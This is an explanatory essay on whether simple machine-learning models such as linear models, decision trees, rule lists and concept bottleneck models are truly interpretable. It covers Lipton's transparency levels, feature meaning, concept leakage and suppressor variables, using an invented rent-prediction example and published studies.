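# Do simple machine-learning models explain themselves? What transparency requires at each step from input to prediction

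## Simple models and the meanings of transparency

A machine-learning model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. The model takes a set of features (the input variables) for each case and returns a prediction, such as a price, a diagnosis or the probability that a borrower will default. Some models are far too large for anyone to read, such as deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of adjustable numbers. Researchers call these models black boxes. Small linear models, decision trees, rule lists and additive models fit on a single page. Textbooks and research papers often describe them as interpretable by nature, meaning that anyone can find out how the model works by reading it. Researchers disagree about what reading a model involves and how much a person can learn from it.

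### One task, two models

Take an invented case. A letting agency wants to predict the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, from its floor area in square metres, its distance from the city centre in kilometres and the age of the building in years. A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds the results to a constant:

rent = 300 + 12 × area − 40 × distance − 2 × age

The model predicts 300 + 720 − 200 − 60 = 760 euros for a 60-square-metre flat, 5 kilometres out, in a 30-year-old building. The general form with n features is f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ, and training determines the constant β and the weights w₁ to wₙ. A logistic model computes the same kind of sum, then passes it through an S-shaped curve to give a probability between 0 and 1. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic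 regression to train its credit models and cites interpretability as a reason.

A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. One with three splits might look like this:

- Is the floor area 50 square metres or less?
  - If yes: is the flat within 3 kilometres of the centre? Yes, 780 euros; no, 600 euros.
  - If no: is the building 20 years old or less? Yes, 1,050 euros; no, 820 euros.

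The same flat is larger than 50 square metres and is in an older building, so the tree predicts 820 euros after two comparisons, neither of which uses the flat's distance from the centre. The standard training method for such trees, CART (classification and regression trees), tries every feature and every threshold in the data and keeps the split that leaves the smallest error when each side predicts its own average. It repeats the search within each side until the tree reaches a set size, then prunes branches until it reaches an acceptable balance between size and accuracy.

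A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader checks in order, stopping at the first one that fits. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete example, which the CORELS algorithm learned from criminal records in Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20; otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; otherwise, if the person has more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

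An additive model (in full, a generalized additive model, or GAM) adds up one term per input, as a linear model does, but replaces each weight with a curve: f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ). In the rent example, the curve for distance could fall steeply over the first three kilometres and then flatten out, which no single weight can express.

### The claim that the model is its own explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a leading defender of such models for decisions in medicine and criminal justice. Models that are interpretable from the start, Rudin writes, "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". She contrasts them with a second model built afterwards to explain a black box, which may misdescribe it. Recent work repeats the idea almost unchanged. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning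 Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes inherently interpretable models as directly understandable without additional tools. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language-model research, uses "intrinsic interpretability" for designs in which the explanation is inseparable from the computation. It adds that the label once covered little beyond linear and additive models.

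The claim that simple models explain themselves requires that the model be a faithful record of what it computes, and that a person can understand and use that record. The first requirement is much easier to meet. A complete printout of a neural network's parameters also meets it, but explains nothing to anyone. Faithfulness alone therefore doesn't distinguish a three-line rule list from a neural network.

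Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain and has no all-purpose definition. In her account, an interpretable model is usually one whose form is constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain (for instance, that a prediction may only rise as a certain feature rises). This leaves several things unspecified, including who the model must be useful to. For tabular data, she often favours sparse models, which have few features or rules, because people can hold only about seven items in mind, give or take two. She also describes a spectrum, from models whose variables a reader can follow jointly to models with a single light constraint.

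### Why people find linear models and trees readable

In *ML Interpretability* (2022), Tim Räz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, identifies four properties that make linear models graspable. One is their simple geometry. A linear model is a straight line for one feature, a flat plane for two, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a plane, for more. Nobody can draw the whole picture for four or more features, but Räz thinks it implausible that this makes such models wholly uninterpretable, so the picture cannot be essential. Another property is that the weights translate directly into behaviour. The weight of 12 in the rent formula means that each extra square metre adds 12 euros to the prediction, whereas a single parameter in a deep network has no such plain relation to the output.

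His other two properties concern the form of the function. A linear model is additive, which means that each feature makes its own contribution, without interactions in which one feature's effect depends on the value of another. A given change in a feature also has the same effect everywhere. For example, ten more square metres add 120 euros to the predicted rent of both a studio and a villa. Only linear functions behave this way, and a reader who knows how the model responds to changes at one point knows how it responds at every point.

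Trees lack that last property altogether. Enlarge the example flat from 60 to 70 square metres and the tree still predicts 820 euros. Shrink it to 50 and the prediction drops to 600, because the flat now falls under the question about distance. Räz's reasons for calling trees readable are accordingly different ones:

- The model is constant over simple regions of the input space, and a drawing of the tree displays those regions even when there are too many features to plot.
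- Each region has a short description, namely the answers that lead to it. An arbitrary division of the input space into boxes could be very awkward to put into words; repeated two-way splitting rules that out.
- A prediction comes from a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, which is easy to follow. Räz cites a standard statistics textbook that suspects trees are popular in medicine because they resemble the way a doctor thinks.
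- Training picks out the features that account for most of the variation and leaves the rest aside.

A reader understands a linear model from the bottom up, one contribution at a time, and a tree from the top down, starting with how it divides the cases. Räz treats these as separate paradigms of interpretability. No familiar mathematical property covers both kinds of model, since small trees are generally not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone. Only constant functions belong to both families, represented by a tree with no splits or a linear model whose weights are all zero.

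Räz adds that only small trees count as readable, because a tree that may grow without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly. "Small" has no exact cutoff, so he treats interpretability as a matter of degree. It falls with more inputs, a larger model, more irregular curves for single features, and more complex interactions. These dimensions do not combine into a single score. A small tree can contain interactions among three or four features and still be easy to follow, because the interactions have a simple form.

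### Lipton's three levels

Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, suspected instead that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided transparency, or a person's understanding of how a model works, into three levels.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Anyone can do this for the rent formula with a pencil. Lipton notes that this requirement can refer to the size of the model or to the number of steps in one prediction, since a large model may need only a few steps for each prediction. A balanced tree with ten levels of questions has 1,023 splits, yet any single case passes through only ten of them. A person could check one prediction in a minute and still not know what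 the tree does in general. In a linear model, both measures grow with the number of features. A thousand features mean a thousand weights to read and, unless many inputs are zero, about a thousand products to add.

*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs does not meet this requirement, even if it has few inputs.

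*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface (the error as a function of the weights) and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep learning has no comparable guarantee. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, the KDnuggets blog post that preceded the paper, Lipton describes algorithmic transparency as understanding how the algorithm chose a model from its family. He observes that this is seldom what people outside the field mean when they ask for interpretability; they want to know about the particular model they are dealing with.

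A model can be transparent at one level and not at another. If the three rent features are renamed A, B and C, a reader can still compute 760 by hand but can't tell what the 12 means. A linear model with a million features may have a well-understood training procedure even though nobody could follow one of its predictions. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a much larger survey, nevertheless treat the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They can do so partly because they redefine algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to follow how the model gets from input to output, which concerns prediction, not training. Under Lipton's definitions the levels are not nested, because the renamed rent formula is simulatable but not decomposable. His version is more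 useful because it distinguishes these failures.

Lipton accepts that people may disagree about what counts as "reasonable time". But human capacity is limited, so their estimates can differ by only a few orders of magnitude, and models of every class can grow too large for all of them. This leads to his best-known conclusion, that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A very wide linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept this point for simulatability. A single perceptron, the smallest neural network, passes their test, while a system with too many simple rules does not.

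Lipton's argument weakens the case for simple models less than it seems to, since few of its supporters defend large ones. Rudin asks for sparsity and Räz for small trees. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) likewise ties the interpretability of trees to limits on their depth and on the number of features and nodes. But Lipton's argument does show that a model's type alone doesn't establish that it is transparent. A judge or a doctor learns very little from hearing that a model is a decision tree without also knowing how big it is and what its questions are.

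A model's form matters even when the model is too large for a person to simulate. In a linear model with a million features, raising one feature by one unit while holding the rest fixed still changes the output by exactly that feature's weight. This partial understanding counts for little under Lipton's levels but does count under Räz's account. Räz also rejects the claim that interpretability is "ill-defined". He argues that mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can nonetheless say clearly whether a given proof works. In the same way, researchers can say clearly what they understand about a linear model and about a tree, even if no single definition covers both. This seems right for the function a model computes, but anyone who calls a model interpretable should still say in which sense, as Lipton demands.

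*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply the missing definition with a formal relative of simulatability. It compares the model's output, translated into human terms, with the answer that a user, given the input in human terms, works out unaided. The model is interpretable to that user if the two match for every input, and partly interpretable if they match only for some. The user has to reach the model's results but need not repeat its calculation. A later paper along the same lines, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), concludes that a user who can reason only in linear terms needs a linear model.

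Under this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation, so interpretability is a property of the model and user together. Checking it on every possible input is infeasible because the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. A ten-by-ten image of black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, roughly 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for a small set of concepts that carries all the information relevant to the task, and check agreement on those. A simple model with a few well-named features nearly has such a set already, provided the user understands the names as they are used in the data.

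### The model, the world and explanations after the fact

Räz's reasons concern what he calls understanding *of* a model, as opposed to understanding something about the world *with* it. Someone who knows that the rent formula subtracts 2 euros for each year of a building's age understands the formula, but may still not know whether ageing itself lowers rents in that city, since old buildings may simply have fewer lifts. Lipton retells a medical case in which a model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, apparently because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A reader could have understood correctly how the model treated asthma and still done patients serious harm by concluding that asthma itself lowered their risk and sending them home.

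Räz uses this distinction to set aside one of Lipton's objections, that the weights of a linear model change when somebody selects different features or prepares the data differently. He agrees that the dependence on feature selection is "a real problem", but assigns it to understanding with the model. This division is fair, but many people who read a weight want to learn about rents or diseases, and a defence of simple models that covers only the function doesn't help them do so. Philosophers also dispute how far one kind of understanding requires the other. Räz reports Emily Sullivan's argument that people's current understanding of models is already enough to learn about the world with them, an argument he and Claus Beisbart have challenged.

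Lipton also distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. A post-hoc explanation gives further information after the fact, often without describing the mechanism, such as a sentence that accompanies a prediction, a heat map over an image, or a set of similar past cases. He remarks that humans are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. People give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces those reasons may differ from the one that produces the decisions.

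In practice, the line between transparent models and those that need post-hoc explanation is blurred, even for simple models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for linear models, trees, rule learners and additive models, yet they also write that linear and logistic models may need it, mainly as visualisation, when the audience is not expert. Sokol and Vogt (2023) base their argument in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* on cases like this. They complain that researchers use "ante-hoc", the usual opposite of "post-hoc", for several different things: transparent models that supposedly explain themselves, systems in which the same model produces both explanation and prediction, models of which some part serves as the explanation, and models whose form respects the constraints of a domain, which is Rudin's sense. They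 point out that meeting domain constraints fits with decomposability and algorithmic transparency but does not require that anyone could simulate the model.

Sokol and Vogt add that all of these uses presuppose an observer, but the literature tends either to leave that observer unspecified or to assume an engineer with domain knowledge. Their standard example is a large decision tree, which is fully transparent because every split can be inspected, but still not comprehensible. An algorithm can restore comprehension by extracting the one short rule that governs a particular case. This happens after training, so the rule is post-hoc in timing, but it comes directly from the tree's structure and is as truthful as the tree. Sokol and Vogt care more about whether the information comes from the model itself or from a separate explanatory model than about when it is extracted. They conclude that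 transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension, because a person or an algorithm still has to reason from the open structure to an answer that suits the person asking.

### From the inputs to the reader

Together, these accounts identify the steps at which a simple model can stop explaining itself, and the rent formula includes all of them. The first step is the inputs. "Floor area" may or may not include the balcony, and a tenant who does not know which cannot check the sum. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) calls this requirement variable interpretability and separates it from the interpretability of the model's structure, because a threshold on a transformed variable may mean nothing to the person who has to apply it. The next step is the weights. The 12 must have a definite meaning, which may depend on which other features are in the formula. Then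 a person has to be able to follow how the parts combine, which is possible with three separate contributions but may not be with many interactions.

A tenant will usually ask about a single prediction, such as why the rent for this flat is 760 euros, and a full printout of the model does not automatically answer that. The prediction also depends on training, which produced these weights although others might have fitted the old contracts nearly as well. Finally, the reader has to be able to use the model, whether to predict its output for another flat, notice when it is wrong, or contest the rent.

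## What the inputs mean

A model is not decomposable if readers can't tell what its inputs mean, as when somebody renames the rent features A, B and C. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, give the example of a column labelled "x12", which may predict the target well but mean nothing to a user. Principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with weighted mixtures of them, also produces inputs that users can't interpret unless someone lists what went into each mixture. Two of the papers that Zytek and colleagues reviewed found that uninterpretable features can be preferable where privacy matters.

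Features also lose their meaning through heavy processing, or because another model produced them. Analysts accept these losses mostly for the sake of accuracy.

### Accuracy through engineered features

Lipton describes a trade-off between linear models and deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they often need heavily hand-engineered features to match a network's accuracy. The network takes raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something to the user. His evidence is a hospital study he co-wrote, *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016). It used records of 10,401 stays of at least 12 hours in the paediatric intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The records contain 13 variables, such as heart rate, blood pH and urine output, which the researchers averaged within each hour. The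 models predicted which of 128 diagnoses applied to each patient.

Many hourly values are missing. Staff chart heart rate about once an hour, but they do blood tests about once a day. The gaps are informative because staff decide what to measure partly by how ill a patient seems. The researchers therefore added an indicator for each variable and hour, equal to 1 if the measurement was missing and 0 otherwise.

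A neural network can combine such an indicator with its other inputs, but a linear model can't. Suppose a linear model multiplies the measurement x by w and the indicator m by θ, so they contribute wx + θm to the prediction. When the measurement is missing, x is 0 and m is 1, so the contribution is θ. A real measurement of θ/w would have contributed the same amount. Adding the indicator is therefore equivalent to replacing every missing measurement with θ/w, whether the patient had gone for a walk or was in an emergency.

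To get round this limit, the researchers built 1,040 features by hand, computed over the whole stay and over three shorter windows. These include familiar measures, such as the highest and lowest heart rate, but also the standard deviation of the missing-value indicator, which is highest when a variable is missing exactly half the time. A doctor knows immediately what a heart rate of 140 means but has no comparable sense of what this standard deviation means.

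The study's main measure, the micro-averaged AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct pairing of patient and diagnosis above an incorrect one. A baseline that used only the frequency of each diagnosis reached 0.713.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | hourly values and indicators | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | engineered features | 0.847 |
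| Feed-forward network | hourly values and indicators | 0.842 |
| Feed-forward network | engineered features | 0.867 |
| Recurrent network | hourly values and indicators | 0.873 |

The recurrent network, which processes the sequence hour by hour and carries a memory forward, did best. Feature engineering closed about half of the gap between it and logistic regression, so the linear model no longer had readable inputs and was still less accurate. The feed-forward network came much closer to the recurrent network with the same engineered features.

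The comparison isn't perfectly even. The recurrent network received data from the whole stay, while the other models' hourly inputs covered only three 12-hour stretches. The researchers had also rescaled every variable and adjusted heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure for the patient's age or sex, so the network's inputs weren't quite raw. Logistic regression on hourly values already had 936 inputs, too many for anyone to simulate. Still, the study shows that the trade-off can occur, and Lipton and colleagues ask whether it undermines the linear model's chief advantage. It's less clear how often the trade-off occurs outside time series, and a letting agency with three well-named columns may never face it.

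### Units, scaling and categories

Whoever prepares the data can change every number in a linear model without changing its predictions. If the letting agency records distance in metres instead of kilometres, the weight on distance changes from −40 to −0.04 and the predicted rents stay the same.

Standardisation is a common preparation of this kind. An analyst subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that one unit means one standard deviation. Each new weight is the old weight times the standard deviation, and the constant changes to offset the subtracted averages. For example, an invented risk score adds 0.03 for each mmHg of blood pressure and 0.05 for each year of age, so age has the larger weight. If the standard deviations are 20 mmHg and 10 years, the standardised weights are 0.6 for blood pressure and 0.5 for age. Blood pressure now has the larger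 weight, although every patient's score is unchanged.

Both orders are correct. The 0.05 is the effect of one more year of age on the score, and the 0.5 is the effect of a typical difference in age between patients. But the standardised figure depends on who is in the dataset. At a hospital where ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the same formula gives age a standardised weight of 0.75, which ranks it first again.

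The constant changes its meaning too. The 300 in the rent formula is the predicted rent of a brand-new flat of zero square metres in the exact centre. If the average flat has 60 square metres, lies 5 kilometres out and is 30 years old, subtracting the averages from the inputs turns the constant into 760, the predicted rent of that average flat. In a tree, standardising the inputs makes the questions harder to interpret. With an average floor area of 60 square metres and a standard deviation of 20, the question "Is the floor area 50 square metres or less?" becomes "Is it −0.5 or less?"

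These equivalences hold when training minimises only prediction error. Lasso regression also penalises large weights, so a change of units can change which features it keeps and therefore its predictions.

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) describes one-hot encoding, which turns a categorical input into one column for each possible value, with a 1 if that value is present and a 0 otherwise. These columns always add up to 1, so in a linear model with a constant, infinitely many combinations of constant and weights give the same predictions. Analysts usually drop one column to get a unique solution, and the dropped category becomes the reference. Suppose otherwise identical flats rent for 900 euros in the Centre, 800 in the North and 750 in the South. The South has a weight of −150 if the Centre is the reference,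 and −50 if the North is. The weight is the difference in rent from the reference district, so a tenant who reads it as "the effect of living in the South" will get a different answer depending on which column the analyst dropped.

Binning cuts a number into bands. This changes predictions, because all buildings in a band get the same predicted rent, and the prediction may drop overnight when a building turns 20. Once the bands are fixed, though, their coding again affects only how the weights are read. Suppose rent falls by 60 euros when a building reaches 20 years and by another 40 when it reaches 50. If the newest band is the reference, the oldest band has a weight of −100. If the columns instead stand for "at least 20" and "at least 50", the weight for "at least 50" is −40, and someone who takes that for the whole discount on an old building underestimates it by 60 euros. According to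 Lipton, FICO's credit models bin features such as the average age of a person's accounts and the number of late payments.

### Which features people can use

An analyst can undo much of this before sharing the model. Zytek and colleagues recommend displaying features in their original units and turning one-hot columns back into categories. They note that popular software libraries include a function for one-hot encoding but none for reversing it. They also prefer bands that mean something to the user. "Foothills" and "alpine" are easier to reason about than "2,525 to 3,192 metres", and child-welfare workers relied on age groups such as infant and toddler.

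Their main example comes from that field. Screeners in several American counties use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse. A lasso regression computes the score from more than 400 features, which people selected by hand and wrote in plain language. In user studies, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another counted parents with a missing date of birth, and the model lowered the risk score for it, which one expert said they "can't imagine is protective".

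Rewording fixes the problem with the sibling feature but not with the missing date of birth. Zytek and colleagues therefore distinguish several properties that are often all called "interpretable". A *readable* feature uses vocabulary the user knows. An *understandable* feature refers to a real-world quantity the user can reason about, which the logarithm of humidity usually isn't. A *meaningful* feature is one the user has reason to think is related to the target. The missing date of birth is understandable but not meaningful. They also ask whether a user could recompute the feature from the raw data. A user couldn't recompute "test grade over time" because it could mean the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

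People also want different kinds of features depending on their work. Six clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery found some averages less interpretable than the original signals, and security analysts found raw log entries more useful than summaries. Teachers of online courses instead wanted abstract features, such as "participation" built from viewing hours and homework attempts. This complicates Lipton's trade-off, because feature engineering can add meaning as well as remove it.

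The evidence is still limited. Zytek and colleagues draw mostly on their own projects. *Sibyl* (2021), the child-welfare study behind their main example, leaves the effect of its explanation tool on actual decisions to future work. Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Of these, 30 gave some definition or measure, and only one measured interpretability with users, by asking 35 online workers to calculate feature values from a formula.

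Later research has started to fill the gap. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, built software that translates explanations from the model's features into the user's. They report that it produced more useful explanations than existing systems in their own studies. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) offers a way to score how understandable tabular features are. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, collected such scores for two datasets and selected features for both understandability and accuracy. The resulting explanations looked clearer, but the researchers had not yet tested them on users. Later that year, Rossberg et al. (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, found some measurable changes in explanation quality and suggested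 interviews to study the effect of specialised terms.

### Inputs that another model produces

Choosing better columns doesn't help when the raw input is an image, since a single pixel has no useful meaning. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) proposed letting a neural network produce the readable features. A function g turns the image x into scores for concepts that people have chosen and labelled in advance, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour". A second function f predicts the label from those scores alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). If a radiologist thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that score and see how the prediction changes.

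Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 36,369 knee x-rays, graded for arthritis with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. They trained the two functions in three ways:

- *Independent* training fits f to the true concept labels, without reference to g.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- *Joint* training fits both at once, balancing errors in the concepts against errors in the final label.

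The joint model's accuracy was close to an ordinary network's. It misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% with independent training. On x-rays, its typical error was slightly lower than the ordinary network's (0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale). For birds, f was a single linear layer, which a person can read much like the rent formula, but for x-rays it was itself a small neural network.

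Koh and colleagues compare their method to feature engineering, except that the computer learns how to compute the features. A reader can't recompute "bone spur: 0.7" from the pixels the way they could recompute an average heart rate from the raw signal. They have to trust that the score measures bone spurs and nothing else.

### How concept scores leak

Inputs produced by a network often measure something besides what their names say, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a network scores photographs of a flat between 0 and 1 for "renovated kitchen", and a linear model multiplies that score by 1,000 euros when predicting the rent. The network gives renovated kitchens 0.95 in expensive districts and 0.80 in cheap ones, because the view from the window differs. Both scores correctly count as "yes", but the predicted rents differ by 150 euros, entirely because of the district, which is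 not an input to the linear model. Training the network and the linear model jointly encourages leakage, because it favours any adjustment to the score that reduces the error in the rent, as long as accuracy on kitchens falls only slightly.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by limiting the knee x-ray model to one concept at a time. If the bottleneck works, a model that predicts the concept should do about as well as one given its true value. Models given the true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so their single score must have carried information beyond the concept. Independent and sequential models had errors close to those of the models given the true value. The researchers also mapped which parts of bird photographs influenced each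 score, and found that the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. This is weaker evidence, because they suspect their mapping methods may be ill suited to the task.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in sequential training too. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They did not train it to tell odd digits from even ones, and the concepts themselves could not help with that task because the true answer was always no. Yet a second network that received only the two scores got odd or even right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was possible because a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, "4" and "not 4". A 9 may resemble a 4 more than a 0 does,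 so the scores roughly indicate where each image lies relative to the others.

Another of their experiments measured how much hidden information concept scores can carry. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. If those two disagree, the answer depends entirely on the third. When a "yes" case and a "no" case are chosen at random, the two concepts disagree in both cases a quarter of the time. Ranking that pair from the concepts alone is then right only half the time, so the best possible AUC from the true concepts is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also encoded the third quantity. Adding a spare node for the missing concept did not reliably remove that information from the scores. In a separate digit experiment, forcing the concept representations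 to be uncorrelated didn't stop leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Leakage makes interpretations of the weights in f less reliable. As Mahinpei and colleagues point out, a score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease strongly even if tremors themselves do not. Leakage also makes it unsafe to correct concept scores. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer model that recommends treatment from local biopsies. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers, so the model may encode spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the model's information about spread.

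### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to allow only yes-or-no concepts and train f on the true labels. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only variant that meets the original aims. Researchers disagree about whether this remedy removes leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues say that such models cannot leak by definition, because they define leakage as information beyond what the true concept carries. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage with yes-or-no concepts as weaker but still present. Mahinpei and colleagues add that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about an image. Parisini and colleagues' narrower definition doesn't count this as leakage, but a set of concepts can still predict well for reasons unrelated to their names. The remedy also lowers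 accuracy. In the bird experiment, the error rate was about four percentage points higher with independent training than with joint training.

Concept embedding models replace each concept's score with a vector of numbers, which improves accuracy but leaves more room for hidden information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that they may be less interpretable than the original concept bottleneck models. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead restricts the paths by which concepts can influence each other and the label, and reports less leakage as a result.

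Ordinary testing won't reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage doesn't directly hurt a model's performance, and describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Much recent work has therefore gone into measuring leakage. Parisini and colleagues calculate how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does, and how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do. They found that these scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts. They trace leakage to concept representations with too much capacity, missing concepts, an unsuitable final layer and too little weight on concept accuracy in training.

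By 2026, researchers had not agreed that leakage should always be removed. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some models let f use information from outside the concepts, and that closing this side channel can substantially reduce accuracy. A low leakage score also doesn't show that the concepts explain a prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much extra information about the label the concepts carried in four designs, using a single training run for each. The original design scored 0.052, concept embeddings 0.098, and an energy-based design 0.002. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts didn't have to carry extra information and explained nothing about how it reached the label.

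## What a weight in a linear model says

Even when everyone at the letting agency agrees on what "floor area" means, the only reading of its weight that is always correct is that adding a square metre, with the other inputs unchanged, raises the predicted rent by 12 euros. This follows from the formula alone, regardless of which contracts the agency trained the model on or how accurate the predictions are.

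In a logistic model, the weights act on the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power of its weight, so a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles them. That would raise a borrower's risk of default from 10% to about 18%, or from 50% to about 67%. The weight still gives the exact multiplier for the odds, but you need the borrower's starting probability to convert it into a change in probability.

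Someone filling in a form can change one input and leave the others alone, but the same change may not be possible for a real flat or patient. For example, if a model includes both a building's age and its age squared, nobody can change one without changing the other.

People usually take a feature's weight as evidence that the feature is associated with the target, that it is important, or that changing it would change the target. Each of these conclusions can be wrong even when the model predicts very well and has the best possible weights.

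### Suppressor variables

Brain researchers often train linear classifiers to work out, from many measurement channels, which of two tasks a person was doing. Many of them then assumed that the channels with the largest weights recorded the brain activity behind the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this can be wrong with an example of two channels. The first records the signal z, mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The second records only the disturbance:

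x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = noise

With weights of 1 and −1, the model computes x₁ − x₂ = (z + noise) − noise = z, which is exactly the signal. Both weights are the same size, although x₂ contains none of the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning a feature that has no statistical association with the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Two non-zero weights therefore show only that at least one of the features contains the signal.

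Real channels rarely share exactly the same noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, therefore analysed a more general version. The signal z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model has to say which. The noise in x₁ and x₂ follows a normal distribution with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Since x₂ is pure noise, the best linear estimate of the noise in x₁ is x₂ multiplied by c·s₁/s₂. The best classifier subtracts that estimate from x₁ and checks whether the result is positive. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, its weights are:

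w₁ = a and w₂ = −a·c·s₁/s₂, where a = (1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)^(−1/2)

The weight on x₂ is zero only if the two noises are uncorrelated. If s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature has the slightly larger weight in absolute value. A classifier that uses only x₂ is right half the time, while one that uses only x₁ is right about 87% of the time, because it fails only when the noise exceeds 1 (1.12 standard deviations) in the wrong direction. Using x₂ to estimate the noise in x₁ and subtract it reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29. The remaining noise must then exceed 1.86 standard deviations to cause an error, and accuracy rises to about 97%. Standardising the inputs doesn't remove the problem, since x₂ still has more than half the weight of x₁.

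The size of a feature's weight doesn't show whether the feature is associated with the target. In another of the 2013 examples, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one, although its correlation with the target is 0.04, against 0.83 for the informative channel and 0.92 for the weighted combination. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that an informative feature can have a weight of zero when other features already supply the same information.

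Suppressors also occur outside brain research. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that healthy blood pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and that the disease adds 20. The score "blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100" is 20 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones at any age. A doctor who sees the negative weight on age could easily, and wrongly, conclude that old age protects against the disease.

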